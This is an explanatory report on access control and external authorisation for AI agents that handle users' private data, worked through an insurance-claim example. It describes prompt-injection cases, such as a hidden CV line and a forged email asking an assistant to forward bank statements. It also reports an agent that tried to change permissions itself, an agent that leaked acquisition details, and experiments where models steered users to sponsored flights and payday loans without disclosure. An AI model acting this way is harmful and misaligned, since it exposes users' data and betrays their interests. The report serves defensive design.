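# Access control and external authorisation for AI agents that handle confidential user data

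## The parties, the data and the access an agent needs

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps. It takes a request in ordinary language, calls other software to fetch or change something, reads the result and decides what to do next. Companies already sell such agents as personal assistants. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) cites Amazon's Alexa+, which can place orders and make reservations, and Google's Personal Intelligence, which connects the Gemini model to a user's Gmail, Drive and search history. These tasks require private data. An agent cannot send an email without the user's mail credentials, or buy anything without payment details.

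Access control is the branch of computer security that determines who may read or change what. Under external authorisation, something other than the agent's model decides whether to allow each access. The term "external" is ambiguous, because a check outside the model can still belong to the company that built the agent.

### The parties

Suppose a user who has had a knee operation asks an AI assistant to claim the cost from their insurer. The assistant needs the insurer's terms from the user's email, the medical letters from the clinic and the payment record from the user's bank transactions. The company that provides the assistant trained the model, runs it on its own servers and also sells advertising.

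The user is the agent's principal, the person it acts for. The company is the agent's developer. The mail provider, the clinic and the bank are data holders, which store the records the agent needs. Sometimes a separate firm, the deployer, offers the agent to users, as when an insurer licenses a model and builds the assistant into its own app. In the running example, the developer is also the deployer.

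| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| User | The conversation and the user's own accounts | The request, and the access that each data holder gives the agent |
| Developer | All text that reaches the model; also every tool call and result, if it runs the surrounding software | The model's training, its standing instructions, its memory, and any rules in the developer's own software |
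| Deployer, if separate | Tool calls and results in the software it runs | The choice of model and tools, the policies, the stored credentials |
| Data holder | Its own records and the requests that arrive for them | What its service hands out, and to whom |
| Agent | The request, its instructions and whatever the tools return | Nothing directly; other software carries out the calls it proposes |

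The split between developer and deployer affects what each can observe. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) assumes that the model's vendor usually hosts and logs the model, while another party operates the tools and surrounding software, which the vendor cannot see into. A developer that runs everything can see those parts too. It also controls the training, persona, memory and thresholds at which the system intervenes, which *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) lists as the features that shape the system's responses to a user.

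Security research often leaves out the company that trained the model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) arranges the holders of authority in five layers, none of which is for that company: the human user, the deployer, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tools. Yet *PromptPET* (2026) points out that an agent works only if the user discloses the data to it, whereas the vendor of older software such as a browser ordinarily takes no part in what a user does on a web page. In the example, the user discloses the data to a company that sells advertising, and *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) warns that an assistant could favour an advertiser without the user's knowledge.

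### One request, from sentence to reply

The user types: "File the claim for my knee operation."

1. The sentence goes to the harness, the software that connects the model to its instructions and tools. The harness adds the developer's standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends the whole text to the model. The developer's servers now hold a copy of the request.
2. The model produces a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and its arguments. Here it is a mail search for the clinic's name. The model needs no password to write this.
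3. The harness attaches a credential, typically a token (a string that stands for access the user has granted), and forwards the call to the mail provider. The credential sits with the harness, so whoever runs the harness can use it.
4. The mail provider checks the credential and returns the matching messages. It receives a search and a token; it does not receive the sentence that led to them.
5. The harness adds the messages to the text the model works from. A second copy of the correspondence now exists, on the developer's side. The harness and model repeat steps 2 to 5 with the clinic and the bank.
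6. The harness submits the completed form to the insurer, with the medical letter and proof of payment attached. The insurer keeps its own copy.
7. The model writes a reply with the claim number, and the harness shows it to the user.

The task ends at step 7, but copies of the user's data remain. Besides the originals, there may be copies in the conversation history, a server log, the assistant's memory and the insurer's file. *PromptPET* explains that users have little control over the provider's copies because providers may train on them, keep them for human or safety review after the user deletes them, or be legally required to preserve them. Users also have little control over copies held by other recipients. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that gives a user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table and tries another, while the first restaurant still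 has the address. Similarly, if the assistant had first uploaded the medical letter to the wrong insurer, correcting the mistake later would not have retrieved the letter.

Where the harness runs affects step 3 more than step 5. According to Stanley and colleagues, the model is often on a remote server while the harness runs on the user's own machine. The mail credential can then stay on the user's machine, but the messages the harness fetches are still sent to the model's host unless the design prevents it.

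### Identity, permission and the checks between them

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines two terms that are useful for judging these steps. Authentication is verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorisation is granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is any entity that can hold such access, not only the user an agent serves. At step 4 the mail provider authenticates the assistant, but this does not settle whether handling a knee claim entitles the assistant to read the user's letters from a divorce lawyer.

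In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a product developer reports running into this gap. His team was testing an office assistant that could file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was out and the deadline was the next day, the agent skipped the request form and within seconds tried to change the permission itself. The sign-in was valid throughout. The article recommends that the agent's own connection only be able to check access, while a separate service holds the credential that can change it. This is one anecdote, without figures on how often agents behave this way.

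Saltzer and Schroeder also set out design principles, two of which apply directly to agents. Least privilege means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Surapani and colleagues apply this rule to agents at several levels. In the insurance claim, the assistant gets no tool for making payments. It can search mail only while it collects evidence, and the search covers only the clinic and the insurer. The bank tool returns the one payment to the clinic instead of a month's statement. A sub-agent that the assistant starts to fill in the form gets no access to the mailbox.

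The other principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object. The two authors cautioned designers to be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. If the user withdraws mailbox access at noon and the mail service continues to rely on a check from eleven o'clock, the assistant can still read the user's mail.

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, argue that an agent's work needs a separate authorisation at each boundary between parties, because permission to read a document does not necessarily include permission to pass it on. In the claim, the user's one-sentence request leads to four decisions: whether the assistant may read a medical letter, disclose it to the hosted model, perhaps share it with a sub-agent, and attach it to the form. The disclosure to the hosted model is easy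 to overlook because it looks like part of the assistant's normal operation, but it gives the developer the letter.

### The confused deputy

A system can check every access and still allow one it should refuse. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example, from Hardy's time at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a system directory, and gave it permission to write files there so that it could update a file of usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

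A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone gets to use its privileges for the wrong party. Hardy attributed the compiler's fault to its two sources of authority, the company and the user. The compiler could not specify whose authority it was using to open a given file. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and carries the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file could not supply one for that file.

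An agent that reads other people's text is open to a version of this called prompt injection, in which someone places text in the material the agent reads and the model treats it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it. A stranger could similarly send the insurance claimant an email with a hidden request to forward recent bank statements "for verification". The stranger has no access to the bank, but the assistant does. Surapani and colleagues trace a similar path through an inbox of invoices, where the final service authenticates the caller correctly but cannot detect that a stranger's message caused the request.

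Hardy could repair his compiler, but David C doubts that anyone can repair a language model in the same way, because the model only predicts the next token (a fragment of text) and has no built-in division between instructions and data. He calls it "inherently confusable" and recommends conventional software that limits what the system can do, whatever text reaches the model. He also repeats a rule from a discussion between two practitioners: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the insurance assistant would lose access to the bank while the model reads strangers' mail. This would stop the forwarding attack, but the claim needs facts from both the bank and the mail, so the designer would have to split the job into parts.

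### Steps chosen at run time

Tymshare's compiler followed fixed code, but an agent decides its steps as it works. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent's plan is often incomplete when the user delegates authority. For example, the assistant may learn from the clinic's letter about a separate physiotherapy bill that was sent to another email account and paid from a joint bank account. The user could not have listed those sources at the outset. A grant wide enough to cover them would also cover much else, while a narrow one would stop the work or require the assistant to keep asking the user questions.

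The name of a permission also doesn't reveal how the agent will use it. In their survey *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) observe that an agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links. They also argue that no program can determine in advance, for every possible agent, whether it will stay within a fixed set of permissions. Their proof uses a hypothetical agent that performs a forbidden deletion only if some arbitrary computation finishes, which no general method can predict.

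The result applies only to prediction, and a gate that blocks the deletion when the call arrives doesn't need to predict anything. However, such a gate cannot distinguish a good use of a permitted read from a bad one, a problem that the survey's email example illustrates better than its theorem. Misuse of a permitted read can cause harm even without an attacker. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 case in which a startup's agent sent confidential information about a prospective acquisition to an outside party, then sent an apology that nobody had approved.

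### Outside the model, outside the developer

Two controls on the insurance assistant show why the location of a check matters. Suppose first that the developer adds a gateway to its harness that blocks outgoing messages to anyone except the insurer. The stranger's email may still lead the model to propose forwarding the bank statements, but the gateway drops the call. The gateway is outside the model, so nothing the model writes can alter it. But the developer's engineers can change the rule. They could add an exception for the company's advertising department, and the user would have no way of noticing.

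Suppose the bank issues the assistant a credential that only lets it read transactions from one account and expires at the end of the month. The bank will reject any payment order the assistant sends, whether the order came from instructions injected through an email, a mistake by the model or a decision by the developer's management. Because the bank controls the credential, the developer cannot widen its access alone, and the user can cancel it at the bank.

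Much current research secures the first kind. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) treats the agent as untrusted but assumes that the platform, the proxy that every call passes through, the connector to the data and the owner of the data policy can be trusted. *Bounded Agents* (2026) likewise assumes that no adversary can compromise the components that decide on and enforce access, or the store of audit records. These assumptions are reasonable for a company that wants to protect its own systems from its own agent. The insurance claimant is in a different position, because the developer may run all those trusted components. Stanley and colleagues' system, GAAP, requires less trust. It runs beside the harness, often on the user's machine, and does not rely on the model's provider to keep data private. Even then, the protection would last only as long as the developer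 could not replace the software through a routine update.

The bank's check also has limits. It can't control what happens to the transactions once they are on the developer's servers. It also gives power to the bank, which has its own interests. *Delegation Rights* (2026) models this power as a veto that a platform controlling account access can use to respond to security risks, but also to shut out an agent the user has authorised. The paper proposes protecting an authorised agent from exclusion if it meets verifiable requirements, including that the user can revoke its access and that others can audit it. Without a rule like this, a bank that sells its own budgeting assistant could block the one the user chose and cite security as the reason.

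## How the developer's interests shape what the agent does

Economists would call the insurance claimant's situation a principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act for it. This can go wrong when the two want different things (diverging interests), when the agent knows something the principal doesn't (hidden information), and when the principal can't watch the agent at work (hidden action). A car owner faces all three at a garage, where the mechanic earns more from a longer repair, knows more about engines and works out of sight.

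The company that runs the assistant knows which advertisers pay it and what standing instructions the model receives. A claimant using the assistant sees only the final reply, not the mail searches that produced it or what the company did with the results.

Unlike a mechanic, who wants money, a language model has no income to protect. The competing interest belongs to the company that develops the model. The user relies on that company, which may decide that the model should favour an advertiser. The company in turn relies on the model, which may misread an instruction or obey a stranger's email. A gateway that the company controls can guard against the model's errors, but not against the company's own decisions.

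An agent can usually serve both the user and the company, since both want the claim filed. Their interests conflict when the user asks for a physiotherapist and one clinic pays for referrals. Advertising already brings in large sums. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) cites an August 2026 statement by OpenAI that ads in ChatGPT had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue. Under the launch terms, users could avoid the ads by paying for a higher plan or accepting fewer free messages, so the company may have different incentives towards two people who use the same assistant.

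A company may not detect hidden action even in its own measurements. *TourMart* (2026), which proposes a way to audit commission steering by AI travel agents, gives the example of A/B testing, in which a platform shows two versions of a message to different customers and counts the bookings. A message that pushes travellers towards a worse trip with a higher commission can raise bookings as much as one that recommends a better trip. A product team could therefore adopt the first message without anyone deciding to mislead customers.

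### Where the company's interest enters

The developer's influence is hardest to inspect when it comes through training. In reinforcement learning, a scoring rule rates the model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. If the score rewards purchases or return visits, the model may learn to favour a partner without being instructed to, and an outsider who read every instruction it receives would find no sign of this. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions reward-based training as one way to build in a preference for sponsors, but tests only written instructions.

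*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) imagines a shopping assistant whose system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, favours one seller. The user sets a maximum price and gets the item for less, so nothing seems wrong, but another seller had it cheaper. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) gives a similar example that includes a commission. A system prompt is easier to check than training, provided someone outside the company may read it. According to *TourMart*, travel platforms have internal rules against steering, such as a ban on listing higher-commission trips first, but outsiders can't audit these rules, and they fail silently when the model's behaviour drifts.

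A company can also influence choices through the tools it supplies. *The Quiet Bundling*, published in the newsletter Free Systems, reports an experiment with two programming agents, Claude Code (running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) and Codex (running OpenAI's GPT-5.3). The researchers gave each agent 25 programming tasks that required an outside AI service and repeated every task five times. When free to choose, Claude Code chose Anthropic's service in more than 80% of runs, and Codex chose OpenAI's nearly every time. The researchers then told each agent that the rival's service was faster and better documented, citing invented benchmark figures. Codex mostly switched, while Claude Code stayed with Anthropic in 88% of runs.

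Free Systems repeated the test with the same Claude model but without Claude Code. The model chose Anthropic's service in 22% of runs, and in 16% after reading the praise for OpenAI. Free Systems attribute the difference to a short description of an Anthropic tool that comes with Claude Code. The description only states when the tool should activate, but the model cited it in its written reasoning as a reason to choose Anthropic. The comparison removed all of Claude Code's software at once, so it shows that the software mattered but does not prove that this one description was responsible. The researchers also found no meaningful tendency for either agent to give higher marks to code that carried its own company's name. A default can therefore affect one kind of decision without affecting another, even if the company intended neither result.

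Tools from other firms also expose an agent to those firms' interests. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. It found evidence of advertising on 0.57% of 101,363 servers open to anyone, a figure it treats as a lower bound because it could not test servers that require a login. Only 9.3% of 6,499 ads carried an explicit "sponsored" label, and 64.9% of the links concealed their destination.

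Even a labelled ad reaches the model before the user, and the model may leave the label out of its answer. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that each paid result carry its label in a separate data field, which the user's app would display regardless of what the model writes. The model could not then omit the label, but the app's developer could still choose not to show it.

Labels may also change what the agent picks. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) found that shopping agents were less likely to choose products tagged as sponsored and more likely to choose those the platform endorsed. A platform that wants to promote a product therefore has a reason to label it as endorsed rather than sponsored.

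Memory gives an agent more information that it can use in the company's interest. *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), explains that an agent with lasting memory can compare prices with what it has learned about a user's preferences and willingness to pay. It can also infer money trouble or declining health from data it gathered for unrelated tasks. The insurance assistant might remember from the bank records that the claimant never looks for a cheaper hotel. That would help it book a room the claimant likes, but it would be just as useful to a hotel partner that wants to sell an expensive one.

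A company can also reuse what the agent learned without changing the agent's behaviour. If the assistant files the knee claim perfectly and the company later uses the diagnosis for advertising or to train a model, no reply to the claimant would look biased. Genasci Smith and colleagues compare this with a lawyer who trades shares on a client's information, which breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing. They also describe a shopping agent whose operator collects intelligence about competitors from the purchases it makes for users. The common protocols that connect agents to tools do not limit such commercial use. *AI loyalty* (2020) raised the same concern before today's agents existed, warning of assistants that build and sell detailed user profiles.

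### Experiments with sponsored recommendations

Wu and colleagues ran the main test of what a model does when the developer's interests conflict with the user's. They told 23 models to act as the assistant of a flight-booking company. The system prompt named several sponsoring airlines and encouraged the model to favour them, but did not require it. A user then asked for a flight, and the model could choose between a cheap one and a sponsored one at roughly twice the price. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user, and drew the sponsoring airlines at random each time so that any bias towards particular brands would not distort the result.

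Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in 50% and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Wu and colleagues measured an average rate of 64.1% for users whose message suggested a well-paid occupation and 48.6% for users who seemed poor.

In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model brought up a sponsored alternative in at least some trials, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in all of them. The researchers detected no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers. But on average, the models failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of the cases in which they brought up a sponsored flight, so a user could have checked every fact in such an answer without learning why the flight was included.

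The last experiment tested whether models would promote a product that could do serious harm. A user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". A model could therefore have followed the prompt without recommending any lender. Claude 4.5 Opus promoted the loans in 0 to 1% of trials, while the other models in this test did so in more than 60%.

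The travel blog View from the Wing objects, in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, that these results show only that models follow instructions, which is usually a virtue, and that the cheapest flight is not always the best one for the user. Both points are reasonable. Wu and colleagues wrote the sponsorship prompts themselves, so their percentages don't measure how often commercial products steer people. Pouryousef and colleagues cite an audit of real advertising in ChatGPT that found the ads below the answer, separate from the model's text. But following instructions can also harm users, because if one sentence from the company can change the advice, users' protection depends on the company not writing it.

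In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on ten models whose weights anyone can download and two from OpenAI, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The downloadable models favoured the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, and the OpenAI models in 53.0%. The researchers used other language models to score the replies, and the averages depend heavily on which one did the scoring. For the same 1,000 replies from the downloadable models, the rate was 47%, 65% or 71%. The finding that models often favour sponsors holds despite this variation, but small differences between models should carry little weight.

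Maier and colleagues then tested a change users could make themselves, adding a sentence to the user's message that asked for a neutral comparison table of all flights and then the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0% for the downloadable models and to zero for the two from OpenAI. The paper's title credits the table, but the sentence also told the model how to choose. A different sentence, which asked for the cheapest acceptable flight but not a table, reduced the rates to 2.4% and 6.5%. Most of the effect may come from giving the model a clear rule that doesn't let it favour the sponsor.

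That remedy works when the user suspects a problem and can state what a good answer looks like. Maier and colleagues stress that the payday-loan test is an exception. The downloadable models promoted the loans in 958 of 1,000 trials and the two OpenAI models in 200 of 200. These figures come from a keyword count, which also includes replies that warn against payday loans. The researchers read 30 replies and estimated that such errors inflate the count by less than 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish a figure that low. They argue that a comparison prompt would not help a person in financial distress, who cannot compare offers, but they tested the prompt only on flights. They conclude that safety training is the only control left. The low rate for Claude 4.5 Opus suggests that training can work, but the developer controls that training and can change it.

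In the flight tests, the agent always belongs to the booking company. *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?*, by Wadi and Ma, instead varies which party a shopping agent works for, according to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026). *Selective Elicitation* also summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 human participants. People chose sponsored e-books much more often when a chatbot actively promoted them than when the books appeared as ordinary search results. But when offered a choice between keeping the book and taking a dollar, the chatbot's customers were not significantly less keen on their books. The experiments therefore did not establish that the chatbot's persuasion left people worse off.

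### From steering to misuse of private data

The flight and loan experiments measure how models steer recommendations. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Maier and colleagues gave a model confidential letters or bank statements and then checked whether it exploited them for the company. A high rate of recommending sponsored flights therefore does not show how often a model would misuse confidential data.

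Maier and colleagues varied the user's stated wealth and the company's commission in 1,200 trials with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the sponsored rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by 78 to 80 points. This is partly reasonable because a wealthy traveller can better afford an expensive seat. But the two flights had comparable schedules, and the richer user got the worse deal because the model had been given their wealth. An assistant connected to a bank account has that information even if the user never states it. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, so the test would need repeating on current agents with real account data.

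*When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) describes a related leak to outsiders, in which sellers infer what a buyer would pay from how the buyer's agent describes that buyer. Misuse for the company's own benefit requires a different test. A researcher could plant an invented diagnosis in a test mailbox, give the agent a system prompt from a company with an interest in health data, and ask for help with something unrelated. If the diagnosis then appeared in a tool call that served only the company, the agent would have misused it. No test of the model's behaviour can reveal a developer copying the diagnosis from its own server logs, because the model takes no part in the copying.

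### Amazon's shopping agent

Amazon offers a commercial example of the conflict. In April 2025 it introduced Buy for Me, an agent that can buy products Amazon doesn't stock from other companies' websites while the customer stays in Amazon's app. In May 2026 it combined this with other features in Alexa for Shopping. Genasci Smith and colleagues report that Alexa for Shopping uses the customer's full shopping history, preferences and audio data to recommend and buy products.

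They infer that Amazon has an incentive to keep customers in its app, to capture data even on purchases from competitors, and perhaps to steer recommendations towards its advertising partners. They also report that customers don't learn how the agent weighs Amazon's products against others, or whether its recommendations put the customer, Amazon's profit margin or its advertisers first. They present no evidence that the agent has steered a purchase or misused a record. The flight experiments can't provide that evidence, because they did not include Amazon's agent.

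ProMarket makes a related point about Rufus, another Amazon shopping assistant. Shoppers who used a search engine, then a shop and perhaps a review site could decide how far to trust each. An assistant built into the shop finds the products, compares them and recommends one in a single answer. This saves the shopper work but removes the comparison between sources that might have exposed a biased recommendation.

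Buy for Me obviously benefits customers by letting them buy products that Amazon lacks. Amazon has most of the evidence on whether the agent also favours Amazon, because it built the agent, offers it to the public, runs the shop and holds the purchase history. In the insurance example, the bank could refuse a request from the assistant. When Alexa for Shopping reads a customer's Amazon history, Amazon is both the developer and the data holder, so no separate company can refuse. An outside researcher could still send matched requests from test accounts and compare the recommendations with prices elsewhere. That might reveal steering, but it would not show what Amazon does with the data afterwards.

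### Whose instructions count

Model developers publish rules on whom their models should obey. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of a business that builds on the model, then the user's. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, calls such a business the operator and allows it to restrict what the Claude models do for users, but not to turn them against users' basic interests.

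*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* quotes a published example in which a business makes the model an agent for "Acme store" and a user asks it to promote a competitor's product. The model may decline, and few people would object, because shop assistants don't normally advertise competing shops and the customer knows this one works for Acme.

Businesses have good reasons to want this kind of control. Wu and colleagues recall that an Air Canada chatbot promised a customer a refund under a policy that did not exist, and the airline eventually had to honour the promise. A model that any user could talk out of its instructions would be useless for customer service. An agent may also have to refuse its user for safety or legal reasons. If the claimant asked the assistant to change the date on the clinic's letter so that the operation fell within the insured period, making the change would help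 the claimant commit fraud.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues against "single-minded loyalty" to the user because one user's interests can conflict with another's and because agents affect people who never chose to deal with them. It also suggests that companies that invest heavily in agents may expect some commercial benefit from how the agents act. This last reason is weaker. A company can charge openly for an agent, and its investment does not justify leaving users unaware that a recommendation was paid for.

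The acceptable cases differ from the troubling ones largely in whether the user can tell that the agent did not help. A user who meets a refusal knows this and can go elsewhere, but the traveller who is offered an unlabelled sponsored flight believes the agent helped. Anthropic and OpenAI could tell users about every restriction in the Acme example without making the product worse, whereas a secret preference for a sponsor stops working once the user knows about it.

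Maier and colleagues point out that a sponsorship cue works because it sits in the system prompt, which models learn to rank above the user's message. When they had users ask the models to disregard any instruction to favour sponsors, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b still recommended the sponsored flight in 13% of trials, the highest rate among the twelve models. They attribute this to how strictly that model follows this ranking. Training that helps a model resist a manipulative user may thus also lead it to resist a user who wants honest advice.

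Anthropic's limit on operators can protect a user from a separate business that deploys the model. It protects users less when the developer runs the assistant itself, because the same company then writes the general rules, the system prompt and the training data. Published rules still give researchers a standard to test a product against, but the company can revise them on its own, and a user cannot verify that the assistant follows them.

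### When misuse pays

A simple calculation shows what would have to change for a company to leave the data alone. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let q be the chance that an improper access succeeds, b the gain if it does, p the chance of detection and L the loss if someone detects it. On average, misuse pays when

q · b > p · L

Suppose one claimant's medical letter is worth $2 to the company's advertising business, and detection would cost $100 in fines and lost customers. If the access always succeeds (q = 1) and the chance of detection (p) is 1%, the company expects to gain $2 and lose $1, so misuse is profitable. If a technical barrier stops four attempts in five (q = 0.2), the expected gain drops to $0.40, which is less than the expected loss of $1. Better detection can also make misuse unprofitable. With q back at 1 and p at 5%, the company expects to gain $2 and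 lose $5. In this example, misuse becomes unprofitable when q falls below 0.5 with p at 1%, or when p rises above 2% with q at 1.

The formula also helps explain why steering may be more attractive than outright data misuse. If the law allows an undisclosed default and customers would hardly care if they found out, L is close to zero and almost any gain makes the default worthwhile. L may be large for a medical letter, but it has no deterrent effect if p is zero.

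How much repetition raises the risk of detection depends on whether the chances are independent, and they rarely are. If each access had an independent 1% chance of detection, a company that did this 1,000 times would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of never being caught. But if nobody outside the company can see its servers, the thousandth access may be as safe as the first, and if an auditor can see them, a single inspection may expose all 1,000. The formula also assumes that someone weighs gains against losses, so it fits a deliberate decision better than a preference that entered through training or an A/B test.

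Each control proposed for agents changes one or more of the four terms, and whether the change lasts depends on who can undo it.

| Control | Term it changes | If the developer can alter the control alone |
|---|---|---|
| Check on each access, outside the model | Lowers q | q stays low for a manipulated agent, but the developer can let itself through |
| Narrow grant with an end date | Lowers q and b, because less data is within reach | The developer can widen or extend the grant |
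| Limits on where data may flow | Lowers b, because the data cannot reach the use that pays | The developer can add an exception for its own use |
| Separation of duties | Lowers q, because a second party must agree | The developer can appoint a second party that always agrees |
| Audit trail | Raises p | The developer can leave out or delete entries |
| Technical limits on the developer's own reading | Lowers q for the developer itself | A software update can remove the limit |
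| Legal duty | Raises L, and also p if the law requires inspections | The developer cannot repeal the law, though weak enforcement keeps p low |

*The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) is more pessimistic than this table. It argues that a service built around a platform's goals, such as advertising revenue and customer retention, cannot also act as a trusted agent for the user. It proposes an agent that the user controls, with the work divided between the user's device and the cloud. The incentive model supports a narrower conclusion. A company with a conflict of interest may still leave the data alone if other parties keep q low or p and L high, but if the company can reset all of these itself, the user has only the company's promise to rely on.

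## Deciding access outside the model

Checking each access lowers the chance that misuse succeeds, but only if the model's output cannot change the result of the check. A rule in the system prompt fails this condition because the model that must obey the rule also interprets it. External authorisation divides the check between two pieces of ordinary software. The policy decision point determines whether the rules permit a request, and the policy enforcement point blocks or forwards the request accordingly. Surapani and colleagues argue that this check should happen at every tool call, when the model's text begins to affect data and services outside the model.

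### From a proposed call to a decision

In the insurance claim, a single call would pass through these steps:

1. The model proposes a call, such as a mail search for letters from the clinic.
2. The enforcement point intercepts the call. It holds the mail credential, so the model has no other route to the mailbox.
3. The enforcement point translates the call into facts that a rule can refer to: which agent is acting, for which user, what operation it wants, on which records, with what arguments and for what task. The agent's identity has to come from the platform. If it came from the call, a manipulated agent could pose as another agent with wider access.
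4. The decision point compares these facts with the policy and returns one of three answers: allow, deny or hold.
5. The enforcement point forwards an allowed call with the credential attached. If the answer is deny, it returns an error to the model, which can then try something else. If the answer is hold, it stores the call and sends nothing until someone decides.

Most of the facts in step 3 have an obvious source. The sign-in supplies the identity, and the call supplies the operation and its arguments. Purpose is harder to establish, because a mail search looks the same whether it serves the claim or an advertiser. The designer can tie the policy to a task the user has started, so that the agent can access the mailbox only while a claim is in progress. The designer can also have the model state its purpose with each call, but the policy then depends on the model to state it accurately.

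### A policy for the insurance claim

A policy for the running example might read like this (the details are invented):

```
For the assistant, acting for this user, while the knee claim is open:

1. ALLOW  searching mail, if the sender is the clinic or the insurer
          and the message is dated 1 March or later.
2. ALLOW  reading bank transactions, if the payee is the clinic.
3. HOLD   sending documents to the insurer, until the user confirms.
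4. DENY   any payment or transfer.
5. DENY   everything that no rule above covers.
```

If the model's first request is a search for mail from the clinic since 1 March, the enforcement point forwards it because the claim is open and the sender and date match rule 1.

The results include a forged message in the clinic's name, with a hidden request to send bank statements to an outside address. The model follows the request and proposes the email. No other rule covers sending anything to that address, so rule 5 applies and the software blocks the email without having to recognise the message as an attack.

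Finally, the model proposes to submit the claim form to the insurer with the surgeon's letter and the proof of payment. Rule 3 applies, so the enforcement point stores the form, the attachments and the recipient, and shows them to the user. If the user confirms, the enforcement point must send exactly what it stored. Otherwise a manipulated model could swap an attachment after the user had reviewed it.

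This policy also has faults. Rule 1 lets in every letter the clinic has sent since March, including one about an unrelated blood test, but leaves out the physiotherapy bill in the other email account.

### What the designs check

The simplest kind of rule depends only on the call. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules about a tool's name and the values of its arguments. It blocks any call that matches no rule, and applies rules that forbid a call before rules that allow it.

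To cope with tasks that change as they go, Progent has a language model write the first policy from the user's request and propose changes when tools return new information. A solver, a program that tests logical formulas, then compares the old policy with the new one. If A(P) is the set of all calls that policy P allows, a change from P to P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

In other words, the new policy must not allow anything the old one refused. If the clinic's letter gives the exact date of the payment, the model can narrow rule 2 to that date without asking anyone. Opening the second email account for the physiotherapy bill would add calls, so it needs approval. If an injected instruction led the model to propose a rule that allows outgoing mail, the solver would flag it as an expansion.

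A rule about tools and arguments can still miss an attack that uses a permitted tool. If the claimant had asked the assistant to pay the clinic's bill, and a forged email supplied a new account number for the clinic, a rule that allows bill payments would let the transfer through. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) therefore checks where sensitive arguments come from. It refuses a payment recipient that appears only in untrusted text, but accepts one that also appears in the user's request.

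This is one of seven checks that AgentCap makes before it issues a capability token, a signed permission for a particular action. The other six confirm that the tool is in the catalogue, the declared purpose is on a list, any required earlier permissions are in place, the new permission doesn't form a forbidden combination with those the agent already holds, the agent's trust score is high enough, and the agent is not locked out. A separate gateway verifies the token before forwarding the call. In the example policy for a bank, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call.

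Each refusal cuts the agent's trust score by 30%. With the default settings, three refusals lower the score from 0.8 to 0.274, and the agent loses all its permissions. This stops an agent that keeps probing for gaps, but it could also lock out a well-behaved agent whose policy is too narrow for its task.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* describes Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), which checks both the request and the data returned. OBPE can narrow a search before sending it to the data holder, then drop records, remove fields and mask text before the result reaches the model. In the claim, it could withhold the letter about the blood test.

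OBPE's policy has two levels. Whoever is responsible for the data defines a ceiling on what any agent may do with it, and the policy for a particular agent can only add restrictions. If the clinic's ceiling excludes psychotherapy notes, nothing the developer writes in the assistant's policy can allow access to them. This protection works only if every call passes through the checkpoint, each call is translated correctly into facts, and the ceiling matches what the clinic intended.

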